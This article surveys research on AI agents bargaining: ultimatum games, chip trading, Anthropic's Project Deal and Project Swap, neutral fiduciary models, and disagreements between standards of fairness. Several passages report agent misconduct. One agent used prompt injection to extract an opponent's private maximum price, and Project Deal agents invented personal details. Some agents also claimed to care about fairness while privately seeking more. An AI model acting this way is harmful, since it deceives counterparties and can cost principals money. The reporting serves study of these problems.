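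Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Llama 3.2's offer fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase. Neither selfishness nor Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this, because multiplying every amount by ten doesn't change how the options compare. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed, and Gemma's rose when it was advising people. Four models also offered more to a person than to an AI, and for DeepSeek the difference was 27 points. Gemma offered people 24 points less.

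To estimate what these offers cost the proposer, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25 percent. A proposer facing a person can then keep at most 75 percent, so offering half gives up a third of the best possible payoff. Offering 20 percent gives up all of it, because the person rejects the offer. For an AI responder, they used the lowest share that the same model had named in that role. When the models decided for themselves against another AI, they gave up between 8 percent (GPT-5 mini) and 96 percent (Llama 3.3) of the best possible payoff. Losses were generally larger against people. When the models advised a person playing against an AI, every model gave up at least 45 percent.

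Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training for politeness may make models poor at maximizing profit. But their measure counts profit lost through stingy offers as well as generous ones. When DeepSeek advised people playing against an AI, it forwent all the profit by recommending an offer of only about 10 percent. As the AI receiving offers, it asked for roughly 13 to 27 percent, depending on the sum, so a responder like itself would have rejected the offer it recommended.

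### Fear of rejection or a norm of fairness

The models' explanations for generous offers were mostly about getting a deal. Many explanations treated rejection as the main danger and recommended giving up money to avoid it, especially when the other player's preferences were unknown. They usually mentioned fairness as a way to make acceptance more likely. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI so that the person would probably get at least something. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations do not reliably reveal how a model arrived at its offer.

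Fear of rejection can explain offers of up to about half the money. It is a weak reason to offer more, because an equal split is already very likely to be accepted. Mistral's advice would have the proposer give up $4 to avoid a rejection that an offer of $5 would almost certainly have prevented. Inequality aversion doesn't explain such offers either. The lowest share Mistral would accept as responder was 47 percent, which would correspond to an envy weight of about 7 in the formula. A player who disliked falling behind that much would never offer 62 percent, as Mistral did when it was the proposer.

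A fairness norm can produce different offers in different situations. Someone who is generous with their own money has good reason to be more careful with a client's, and four of the models offered less when advising a person. But it is harder to see why fairness would require offering a different percentage of $10,000 than of $10.

Two more games would help settle the question, and people have already played both. The first is the dictator game, in which the responder cannot reject the offer. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a set of teaching materials, pairs it with the ultimatum game to separate fear of rejection from altruism. If a model's offers fell sharply in the dictator game, fear of rejection would be the better explanation. The second game gives the proposer a choice between an 8/2 split and an alternative that varies, which would show whether a model's rejections depend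 on what the proposer could have done. Araujo and Uhlig ran neither game, so their results show how much the models offered but leave largely open why they offered it.

### Trading with more than one offer

Unlike the ultimatum game, most real bargaining allows more than one offer. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Every player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for each of the other colours. For example, a player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could swap one for a green chip with a player who valued blue chips at 90 cents, and they would gain 30 and 40 cents respectively. Players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and the people received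 their gains in real money.

Qian and colleagues then ran the same games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, programs written for this game that infer the other players' values from what they accept and reject. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o 62 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, at 42 to 45 percent across the versions, and the Bayesian agents did best, at 74 to 80 percent.

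People and GPT-4o reached nearly the same total in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. Since values were private, this was the only equality both sides could see, even if it did not equalize their gains. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model readily accepted their proposals. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often rejected their proposals.

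Like the generous ultimatum offers, GPT-4o's concessions make acceptance likely at the proposer's expense. They did little harm here because the other side was a copy of the same model and made similar concessions. Qian and colleagues expect a tougher opponent to exploit such a model, but they never mixed the groups, so they could not measure how much it would lose. Both language models date from May 2024, and newer ones may concede less.

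### Measured against an equilibrium

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers newer models and compares them with a theoretical ideal instead of with people. A seller and a buyer negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and the deal becomes worth less to both of them with each round. The ideal is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after every offer. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

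Models negotiating with copies of themselves reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the surplus before the cost of delay was subtracted. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium play, and after subtracting the cost of that delay, only about two thirds of the surplus remained.

Some agents also accepted deals that lost them money, against their instructions. This happened in 19.2 percent of negotiations between the weakest models from each company, 0.6 percent of those between the middle ones and none of those between the strongest. Nearly all of these deals involved two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. Most often, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. An ultimatum game cannot reveal this failure because any positive share is a gain and the responder can see its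 size.

The models split the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, models playing the buyer got 40 percent, compared with about 13 percent in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, they got 71 percent, compared with about 91 percent. A preference for even splits could produce this pattern, but so could failing to appreciate how much bargaining power patience confers, since an agent that underuses its advantage also ends up closer to half.

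Other results count against a general norm of equal division. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. With the strongest Qwen model, the buyer got 91 percent. These differences are evidence against the idea that training for politeness taught all the models to split evenly or to favour buyers. The differences between companies persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language alone does not explain them.

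The agents' statements about fairness were a poor guide to their goals, since some appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning aimed at a larger share for their own side. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, the most aggressive did best. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus in its first offers and ended up with 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. GPT-5.2, which reasoned more about fair splits and covering costs, got 55 percent as a buyer and 43 percent as a seller. When OpenAI models bargained with each other, the stronger model got the larger share. Stronger models also got more when agents traded for real people.

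The principal's instructions affected the split even more than the choice of model did. Each prompt stated in numbers how patient the two sides were, and those numbers accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the buyer's share that the experiment's main factors could explain. The same model can therefore look fair or greedy depending on what its principal tells it about the cost of waiting.

### How people treat an AI bargainer

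When an AI agent bargains with a person, the person's sense of fairness matters as well as the agent's. In March 2026, Fu, Hanaki and Wang had 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points, worth 40 yen each (*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, 2026). The first player made an offer, the second could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a final offer. With each stage of delay, the first player's points kept 60 percent of their value and the second player's kept 40 percent.

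Two selfish players would settle at once. At the last stage the first player could claim all 100 points, so one stage earlier the first player would accept 60. That would leave the second player 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 at the start. The first player should therefore open by offering 16.

GPT-5.4, which played the AI side, offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 openings. This is close to what people offer each other, but when Fu and colleagues asked the model for its reasons in separate runs, it rarely mentioned equality. It mostly argued that the responder would lose a lot from delay, and that 40 would make acceptance attractive while leaving a good share for itself. In one typical explanation, the model correctly put the responder's best alternative at 16 points, but it did so by valuing all 100 points at the last stage and skipping the second stage, where the responder makes the offer.

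GPT-5.4's rejections are harder to explain as strategy. In further separate runs, it accepted an offer of 24 points 30 percent of the time and an offer of 30 points 62 percent of the time. After a rejection, it usually proposed to keep 40 points, which the delay would have reduced to 16, less than either offer. When people do this, economists usually interpret it as punishment for an unfair offer. GPT-5.4 may have learned to imitate that reaction, or it may have compared 40 points with the offer without accounting for the delay.

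The human participants were split into three groups. Some bargained with each other. Others bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive its points. In the third group, each participant had an even chance of being paid either their own earnings or those of an AI that had played the same role against someone else, so the AI's points could become another participant's money.

People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI. Of 130 offers to people, 27 were exactly equal splits, compared with 9 of the offers to the AI. Offers to the AI did not change noticeably when a human was the possible beneficiary, averaging 38.3 points with 11 equal splits.

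Participants accepted about 85 percent of offers below 50 points from other people and 86 percent of such offers from the AI. When a person might receive the AI's earnings, they accepted 97.6 percent. They seem to have accepted more because a rejection could now take money from somebody else. Selfishness would not explain the increase, because a participant's own result counted only half the time under this payment rule, so rejecting an unfair offer cost them less.

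The experiment was small, with 26 people in each situation, and the difference in responses was 18 rejections against 3. It also tested a single model with one pair of discount factors. But it suggests that people become less willing to punish an AI's low offer when a human would lose money as a result, as is usual when an agent bargains for a principal. The beneficiary in Osaka was a fellow participant, most likely another student. People may be less reluctant to reject a low offer when the money would go to a large company.

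## Project Deal and Project Swap: agents trading for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long classified market called Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. The employees then handed over whatever their agents had sold. Project Swap, a more controlled sequel with books, followed in 2026. In both trials, the model that a person's agent ran on affected the result more than the person's instructions did.

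### Four copies of one market

Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adding what the volunteer's agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent. The agents traded on Anthropic's Slack, where a program picked them at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading had begun, and the agents never checked with the people they represented. Anthropic says agents should not work this way outside an experiment.

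The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not learn which it was until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents struck 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

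One participant, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. When it looked for a bike, another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. When Haiku represented the same seller in another version of the market, it sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

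### What the stronger model was worth

Since the same people and goods appeared in every market, Anthropic could compare how each person did with each model. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
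|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These differences are sizable given the median price of $12. Counting both purchases and sales, the average participant in the real market made about 5.4 deals. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would cost its principal about $14, on top of the deals it failed to make. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates cover only completed trades and may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

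Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. They did not make items more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and after Anthropic adjusted for this the advantage shrank to about $1. This suggests that tough tactics added little to what sellers received at a given asking price. But a high asking price may itself be part of bargaining hard, so the result does not show that asking for more is useless. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hard bargaining probably helps more in other settings than in a friendly market among colleagues, which Anthropic did not design to be especially competitive.

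### Satisfied with a worse deal

In the survey, participants scored the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were about 0.2 points out of 7 more satisfied with deals that Opus had made, but chance could easily explain that difference. Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

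The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The middle of the scale means a fair deal, so complaints in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the ranking to be statistically significant. Some of the 11 may also have had good reasons, since purchases differed between the markets and a person might happily pay $5 more for something they really wanted.

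Even so, people probably can't reliably notice when their agent gets them a worse deal. Someone who sells a bike for $38 cannot tell from that deal alone that another agent would have got $65. To judge the price, they would need to know how much the buyer was willing to pay, which buyers have good reason to hide. In the delivery example, a buyer who pays 95 still gains 5 and may think the price fair unless it learns that the seller's cost was only 60. A marketplace that relied on its users' fairness ratings could therefore overlook people whose agents get slightly worse terms in every deal.

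Anthropic found the difference by rerunning the same market with other agents. A firm could check its own agent similarly, by having a second model renegotiate a sample of past deals in simulation. Asking people which kind of help they prefer may be no more reliable than asking them whether a deal was fair. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 people. Participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better results from an agent that negotiated for them.

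### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes the sequel to Project Deal, in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. The employees chatted for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and then their agents pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could test how well the agents had understood their principals' preferences. When the books were compared in pairs, an agent's ranking matched its principal's on 61 percent of pairs, while guessing would match about half. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and says the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, rather than because they traded badly. The same problem had led an agent in Project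 Deal to buy its principal the exact snowboard he already owned.

Project Swap also tested instructions more carefully. According to Colliander, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus produced a gain about six times as large.

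According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. They were following instructions, and if the gap of 0.02 is a guide, their principals lost little on average. Part of the gap may have come from mixing ruthless and cooperative agents, because a ruthless agent gains most when others are willing to concede.

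### Why some models keep winning

Simulated bargaining shows similar differences between models from several companies. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had six models bargain over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played each role 120 times against all six models, including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents both as a buyer and as a seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer.

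GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. It scores close to GPT-4.1 on general reasoning tests, but the two performed very differently at bargaining, so someone who chose an agent by its test scores could be outmatched without warning. *The Automated but Risky Game*, the consumer sales simulation mentioned at the start, also found that weaker models put their users at a disadvantage. According to Ríos and colleagues' summary, some agents also ignored their users' budgets, and others failed to agree on deals that would have benefited both sides.

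Opening offers seem to matter a great deal. In 100 games between copies of the same model, with varying costs and values, the correlation between the first proposal and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers' first proposals did not follow their costs closely, and sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same round number, such as 50.

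Splitting the difference may help explain how an outmatched agent can produce a deal that feels fair. When the two agents in Project Deal split the difference between $75 and $55, each gave up $10. Suppose that in the delivery example the seller's agent opens at 95 and the buyer's at 65. If they split the difference, the price is 80 and each side gets half of the surplus of 40. If a weaker buyer's agent opens at 75 instead, splitting the difference gives a price of 85, so the buyer gets 15 and the seller 25. The two agents have again made equal concessions, and the bargaining looks as fair as before to anyone reading the messages. But they have split the gap between their offers, which can be very different from the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value.

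Giving both sides the same model would remove the difference in skill, but it would not guarantee an even split. Ríos and colleagues also varied the surplus from 10 to 90 in games between identical models. Sellers did better when the surplus was small and buyers when it was large. The advantage shifted from sellers to buyers at a surplus of about 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

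### Friendly agents and manipulative ones

Ruthless agents did slightly better in Project Swap, but the largest set of negotiations had the opposite result. Michelle Vaccaro, an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over employment contracts, leases and other matters. Warm and empathetic agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones, according to Colliander, who cites the MIT Sloan School of Management, where the study took place.

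The two results do not necessarily conflict. An agent can speak warmly without moving on price, whereas the cooperative agents in Project Swap gave up something of value. The subject of the bargaining may also matter. An employment contract covers pay, working hours, holidays and more, and a friendly agent may find it easier to learn which of these the other side cares about, so that the two sides can trade one for another. Agents swapping two books have much less to learn about each other's priorities.

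Some agents in Vaccaro's negotiations tried to undermine the other side's agent instead of persuading it. One tried to extract private information from its opponent through prompt injection, which means putting text into a message that the receiving model may follow as if it were an instruction. An agent that follows the injected text may reveal the highest price its principal would pay. The principal could then pay more without knowing why, since the final price might look ordinary.

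This gives agents one reason to be suspicious of each other, but too much suspicion also does harm. An agent that treated every question as a trick would never tell a seller that its principal needs the goods by Wednesday, even if the seller could easily deliver them by then. Anthropic wants its agents to be wary without becoming "paranoid", according to the Financial Times report mentioned at the start.

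### Loyalty to one side and fairness to the other

Anthropic consulted law firms on the conflict between loyalty to a client and fairness to the other side. This conflict can arise in anything from haggling over a product to customer service disputes and salary negotiations. According to the same report, the company has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules.

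One view is that an agent should get the best deal it honestly can, because the other side has its own representative and an agent that makes concessions to be fair is being generous with its principal's money. Principals who care about fairness can say so. One participant in Project Deal did not want to seem like a haggler to his coworkers, while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". An agent loyal to the first should be accommodating, but being equally accommodating for the second would be disloyal.

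This view works best when both sides have capable representatives. A Haiku agent facing an Opus agent protected its principal poorly, and Anthropic's account contains no sign that Opus won by cheating. A ban on lies and manipulation would therefore have left most of the gap. Asking the stronger agent to hold back would reduce the gap, but the agent would have to know that it was stronger, and its principal would have reason to look for an agent that didn't hold back.

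Another approach is to make sure the weaker side's agent is good enough. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human representatives. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. Given the 61 percent result in Project Swap, that test seems at least as important as an exam in bargaining. These standards would make agents more loyal and competent, and they would protect the other side too, because its agent would also have to meet them.

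A minimum standard still allows inequality above it. Vaccaro thinks powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but warns that differences in bargaining power may grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

Honesty limits an agent's loyalty more clearly than fairness in dividing the surplus does, because people can recognise a false statement without working out a fair price. Project Deal still produced some awkward cases. Rowan's agent, playing a cowboy, told the bike's seller that he was a humble man without much money, after advertising that he had up to $100 to spend. Rowan had asked for the act, and it presumably fooled nobody. Another agent, negotiating a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was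 imitating a person on the internet. The same habit would do real harm if a seller's agent invented a rival buyer offering 76 for the delivery.

### One neutral model instead of two advocates

The conflict between loyalty and fairness changes if a single model takes input from both sides. Yang and Nyarko tested a version of this with 344 people in the United States, who bargained in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. In the scenario, the seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each person's bonus depended on how good the final agreement was for them, including non-monetary benefits, and they did not compete with the other side for it.

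In the control group, each pair's deal was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the pair had made a deal. It promised them confidentiality by design, meaning that it would use what each person revealed only to draft a new proposal. The model could read the agreement and the pair's messages but not their private instructions. Its proposal replaced the original deal only if both people accepted it. Yang and Nyarko call such a model an information fiduciary, a trusted third party that may not use what people tell it against them.

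People have more reason to be open once the price is settled. A buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline during price negotiations, because the seller could use it to demand more. After they agree on a price, the buyer can reveal the deadline safely, since the deal stands unless both sides agree to change it. Yang and Nyarko cite a study by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers knew which location a buyer would like best for a project. Only 42 percent recommended that location before an auction had set the price, compared with 94 percent of the winning suppliers afterwards.

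Both people accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, and both rejected it in only one. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group. People also rated the agreement as fairer to both sides than the control group did (5.55 against 4.84). Older software for improving finished deals had done much worse. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better agreement. Such systems relied on preferences people stated before bargaining and made the pair reopen the negotiation themselves.

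The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They added other terms, such as payment dates, who would handle the transfer, and assurances about the domain. Only 12 of these pairs had included anything besides the price in their own agreement.

A neutral model that adds terms to an agreed deal can make both parties better off, but it doesn't correct a bad price. Suppose the parties in the delivery example have agreed on 80. Delivery on Wednesday instead of Friday is worth another 6 to the buyer and leaves the seller 2 worse off. Immediate payment is worth 5 to the seller and leaves the buyer 1 worse off. If the model adds both terms, the buyer's gain rises from 20 to 25 and the seller's from 20 to 23. If a weak agent had let the price reach 95, the same terms would raise the buyer's gain from 5 to 10 and the seller's from 35 to 38. The buyer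 would still gain 15 less than at a price of 80.

A neutral model that also set the price could correct this, but the parties would again have a reason for secrecy. If they knew the model would set the price at the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, the seller could gain by claiming a cost of 80. It would also matter who ran the model. Yang and Nyarko discuss the objection that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They think the objection is weaker when a model serves two people in a single transaction and does not make money from their information.

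The people in the control group bargained for themselves, so the study does not show that one neutral model beats two AI advocates. Its main outcomes are people's own ratings, and Project Deal gives reason to distrust those. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the interview, or the promise of a deal that benefits both sides, may have raised the ratings. Acceptance by both sides is better evidence, but people may also accept terms that sound sensible but are worth little to them.

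Many of the added terms would matter most if something went wrong, for example if the seller never transferred the domain. But the domain was fictional, so there was nothing to transfer. In Project Deal, colleagues met to exchange goods that mostly cost less than a restaurant meal, and anyone who sold a snowboard but kept it would have had to face the buyer at work. Neither trial tested what an agent does when the other side takes the money and doesn't deliver, or when its own principal doesn't want to hand over the goods.

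## When two agents disagree about what is fair

Two fair-minded agents can fail to reach a deal because they follow different principles of fairness. Suppose a buyer and a seller have a fixed price but still need to choose a delivery schedule. Weekly deliveries are worth 10 to the buyer and 4 to the seller, while monthly deliveries are worth 6 to each. If they can't agree, both get nothing. An agent that maximises the sum of the gains picks weekly deliveries, because 14 is more than 12. So does an agent that follows the Nash bargaining solution, because the product of the gains is 40 for weekly deliveries and 36 for monthly ones. An agent that maximises the smaller gain picks monthly deliveries. If the buyer's agent insists on weekly deliveries and the seller's agent insists on monthly ones, both get nothing, even though both would have gained from either schedule.

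If the agents let chance decide, they can still disagree about the odds. If they choose A with probability p, the buyer expects 6 + 4p and the seller 6 − 2p. The sum of these gains is largest at p = 1, the smaller gain is largest at p = 0, and the product is largest at p = 3/4, where it is 9 × 4.5 = 40.5. Another well-known rule, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so here the agents would choose A about 55 percent of the time.

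Allowing payments would help more. If the buyer could pay the seller 3 for weekly deliveries, each would gain 7 and neither would want B. Bargaining over a price therefore makes this kind of dispute less likely, but agents can still disagree about whether a rival buyer's bid should raise the fair price.

### Agents that learned different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that train their agents separately and let them meet only after deployment. The paper defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the principals rank differently. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain from a change without someone else losing, and an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Agents are in normative disagreement if they learned to maximise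 conflicting welfare functions, which are formulas that score an outcome for both parties together.

Some demands are unreasonable under any impartial formula, meaning one that gives the same score if the parties swap places. No such formula ranks payoffs of (1, 11) above (15, 10). In a symmetric game, where every outcome has a mirror image, tossing a fair coin is acceptable under every impartial formula. The hard cases are asymmetric, like the choice between A and B. Theory does not settle these cases, because each common rule lacks some attractive property. Under Nash's rule, for example, a party can end up worse off when the available payoffs increase. Maximising the sum of the gains or the smaller gain requires comparing one party's gains with the other's, which many theorists think is impossible.

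Stastny and colleagues tested learning agents in four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the simpler one, each player picks one of two options every round. The players earn 4 and 1 if both pick the first, 2 each if both pick the second, and nothing if their choices differ.

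The other bargaining game takes place on a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. A "disagreement coin" goes only to the player of its colour. Always collecting the cooperation coin maximises the total payoff. A formula that also penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

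Agents from separate training runs usually cooperated well in the two games with one obvious form of cooperation. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same standard and much worse if they had learned different ones. Some of the agents used LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Nobody gave these agents a principle of fairness, yet in the simpler bargaining game different training runs settled on different outcomes. Companies could therefore deploy agents with incompatible norms without having chosen those norms.

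### A different norm or a defection?

The other agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a method that cooperates until it detects a defection and then retaliates for a while. Each agent learns one policy that maximises its welfare function and another that minimises the opponent's reward. During play, it compares what the opponent earned with what the opponent would have earned by cooperating, and punishes the opponent for taking too much. But an opponent that takes a disagreement coin because its own standard allows it can appear to be defecting, so the agent may punish it for following a different norm.

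Stastny and colleagues therefore built a norm-adaptive version, which has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the opponent seems to be following a different function, the agent draws again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as real defection. The table gives the scores in the bargaining coin game, on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible result under one of the two standards).

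| Player 1's standard | Player 2: sum | Player 2: sum with inequality penalty | Player 2: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Sum with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when only player 1 was flexible, and to 0.69 when only player 2 was. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two sets had no standard in common.

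The same two standards led to a score of 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player held which. The likely reason is that the coin game favours one player. The players clash when each holds the standard that benefits itself, but if they swap standards, neither asks for more than the other would allow. If so, it does little harm for agents to have different standards unless each principal has picked the one that suits it, which principals have an obvious reason to do.

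### Why flexible agents lose out

An agent that accepts either A or B will end up with B whenever it meets one that accepts only B. Each side therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, as in haggling over a price, even though doing so risks ending with no deal.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the seller's agent plays its part in an equilibrium that leads to B. The buyer cannot get more than 6 against it, because otherwise the buyer would have a reason to deviate from that equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the seller cannot get more than 4 against an agent playing its part in A. If each agent sticks to its own equilibrium, the buyer therefore gets at most 6 and the seller at most 4. The agents can reach this result with a lottery that picks A three times in nine, B four times and no deal twice. An agent that does better than this against stubborn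 opponents must be exploitable by some of them. Without a way to coordinate, the agents may do much worse, since each may punish the other indefinitely.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise of this kind in 2013. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he suggests accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, and the other agent thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11. If you fail to cooperate, each of you gets 8. Accepting 11 while the other agent gets 13 would reward it for its standard. But you can accept 10 if the other agent gets 11, because it then gets less than the 12 you consider fair. The other agent can accept this too, because you get less than the 11 it considers fair for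 you.

Yudkowsky later used a lottery for the same purpose in a work of fiction, and *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) explains the method. Suppose the other side's fair share is F, but it demands a larger amount, D. You accept with a probability just below F/D, so the other side gets slightly less than F on average and gains nothing by demanding more.

If the fair deal gives each side 10 and the other side demands 15, you accept with a probability just under 2/3. The other side then gets slightly less than 10 on average. You average 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3, and together you lose about a third of the surplus on average. Always refusing would be worse, because both sides would get nothing. A seller who insists on 90 for the delivery instead of 80 would face the same odds.

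People already do something similar as a group. An 8/2 offer earns the proposer less on average than an equal split if responders reject it more than 37.5 percent of the time. In the experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 44 percent rejected it when the proposer could have offered 5/5, so the unfair offer would have earned the proposer about 4.5 on average. No responder used a lottery, but proposers could not know whether they faced one who would reject.

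The risk of refusal can be much smaller when failure is costly for the side making the demand. Samin gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The fair payoff is 2, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way, and a crash costs 100. Giving way 97 percent of the time is enough to make the refusal unprofitable:

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

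A seller who has already spent 60 on goods that nobody else wants loses the 60 if the buyer refuses. The buyer can accept a price of 90 almost 8 times in 9 and still leave the seller, on average, with less than the fair gain of 20.

### Two sincere agents

Suppose neither agent is trying to exploit the other, but the buyer's agent thinks 80 is the fair price for the delivery and the seller's agent thinks it is 84. If the seller's agent asks for 84, the seller would gain 24. The buyer's agent thinks the seller deserves only 20, so it accepts just under five times in six. On average, the seller gains almost 20 and the buyer about 13.3. Their combined expected loss is about 6.7, which is more than the 4 they disagree over. If the buyer's agent instead makes a final offer of 80, the buyer would gain 20. The seller's agent thinks the buyer deserves only 16, so it accepts just under four times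 in five, and the combined expected loss is 8.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a method that loses less of the expected gains, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Here the seller would get 20 and the buyer 16 on average, which they could achieve by trading at about 82.2 with a probability of 90 percent. The expected loss is 4, the size of the disagreement. For the delivery schedules, this method gives the buyer 6 and the seller 4, as in the limit that Stastny and colleagues derived.

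Another commenter objected that under Armstrong's method your standard of fairness affects only the other side's payoff, so you could adopt a harsher standard out of spite, or threaten to, without lowering your own payoff. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making each step away from the fair deal slightly worse for the side that asks for it. Agents that trusted each other's reasoning could make this penalty very small.

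In a single deal, an unlucky draw in the lottery looks just like stubbornness. Samin suggests that transparent records of how someone acted in similar situations might help. Such records should be easier to build for an AI agent that makes thousands of deals than for someone selling one house.

### Opponents who don't respond

The lottery deters unfair demands only if the other side adjusts to it. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that an agent following this policy deliberately doesn't adapt to its opponent's demands, because adapting would make it exploitable. The opponent may reason the same way and commit to a high demand, hoping most agents will give in.

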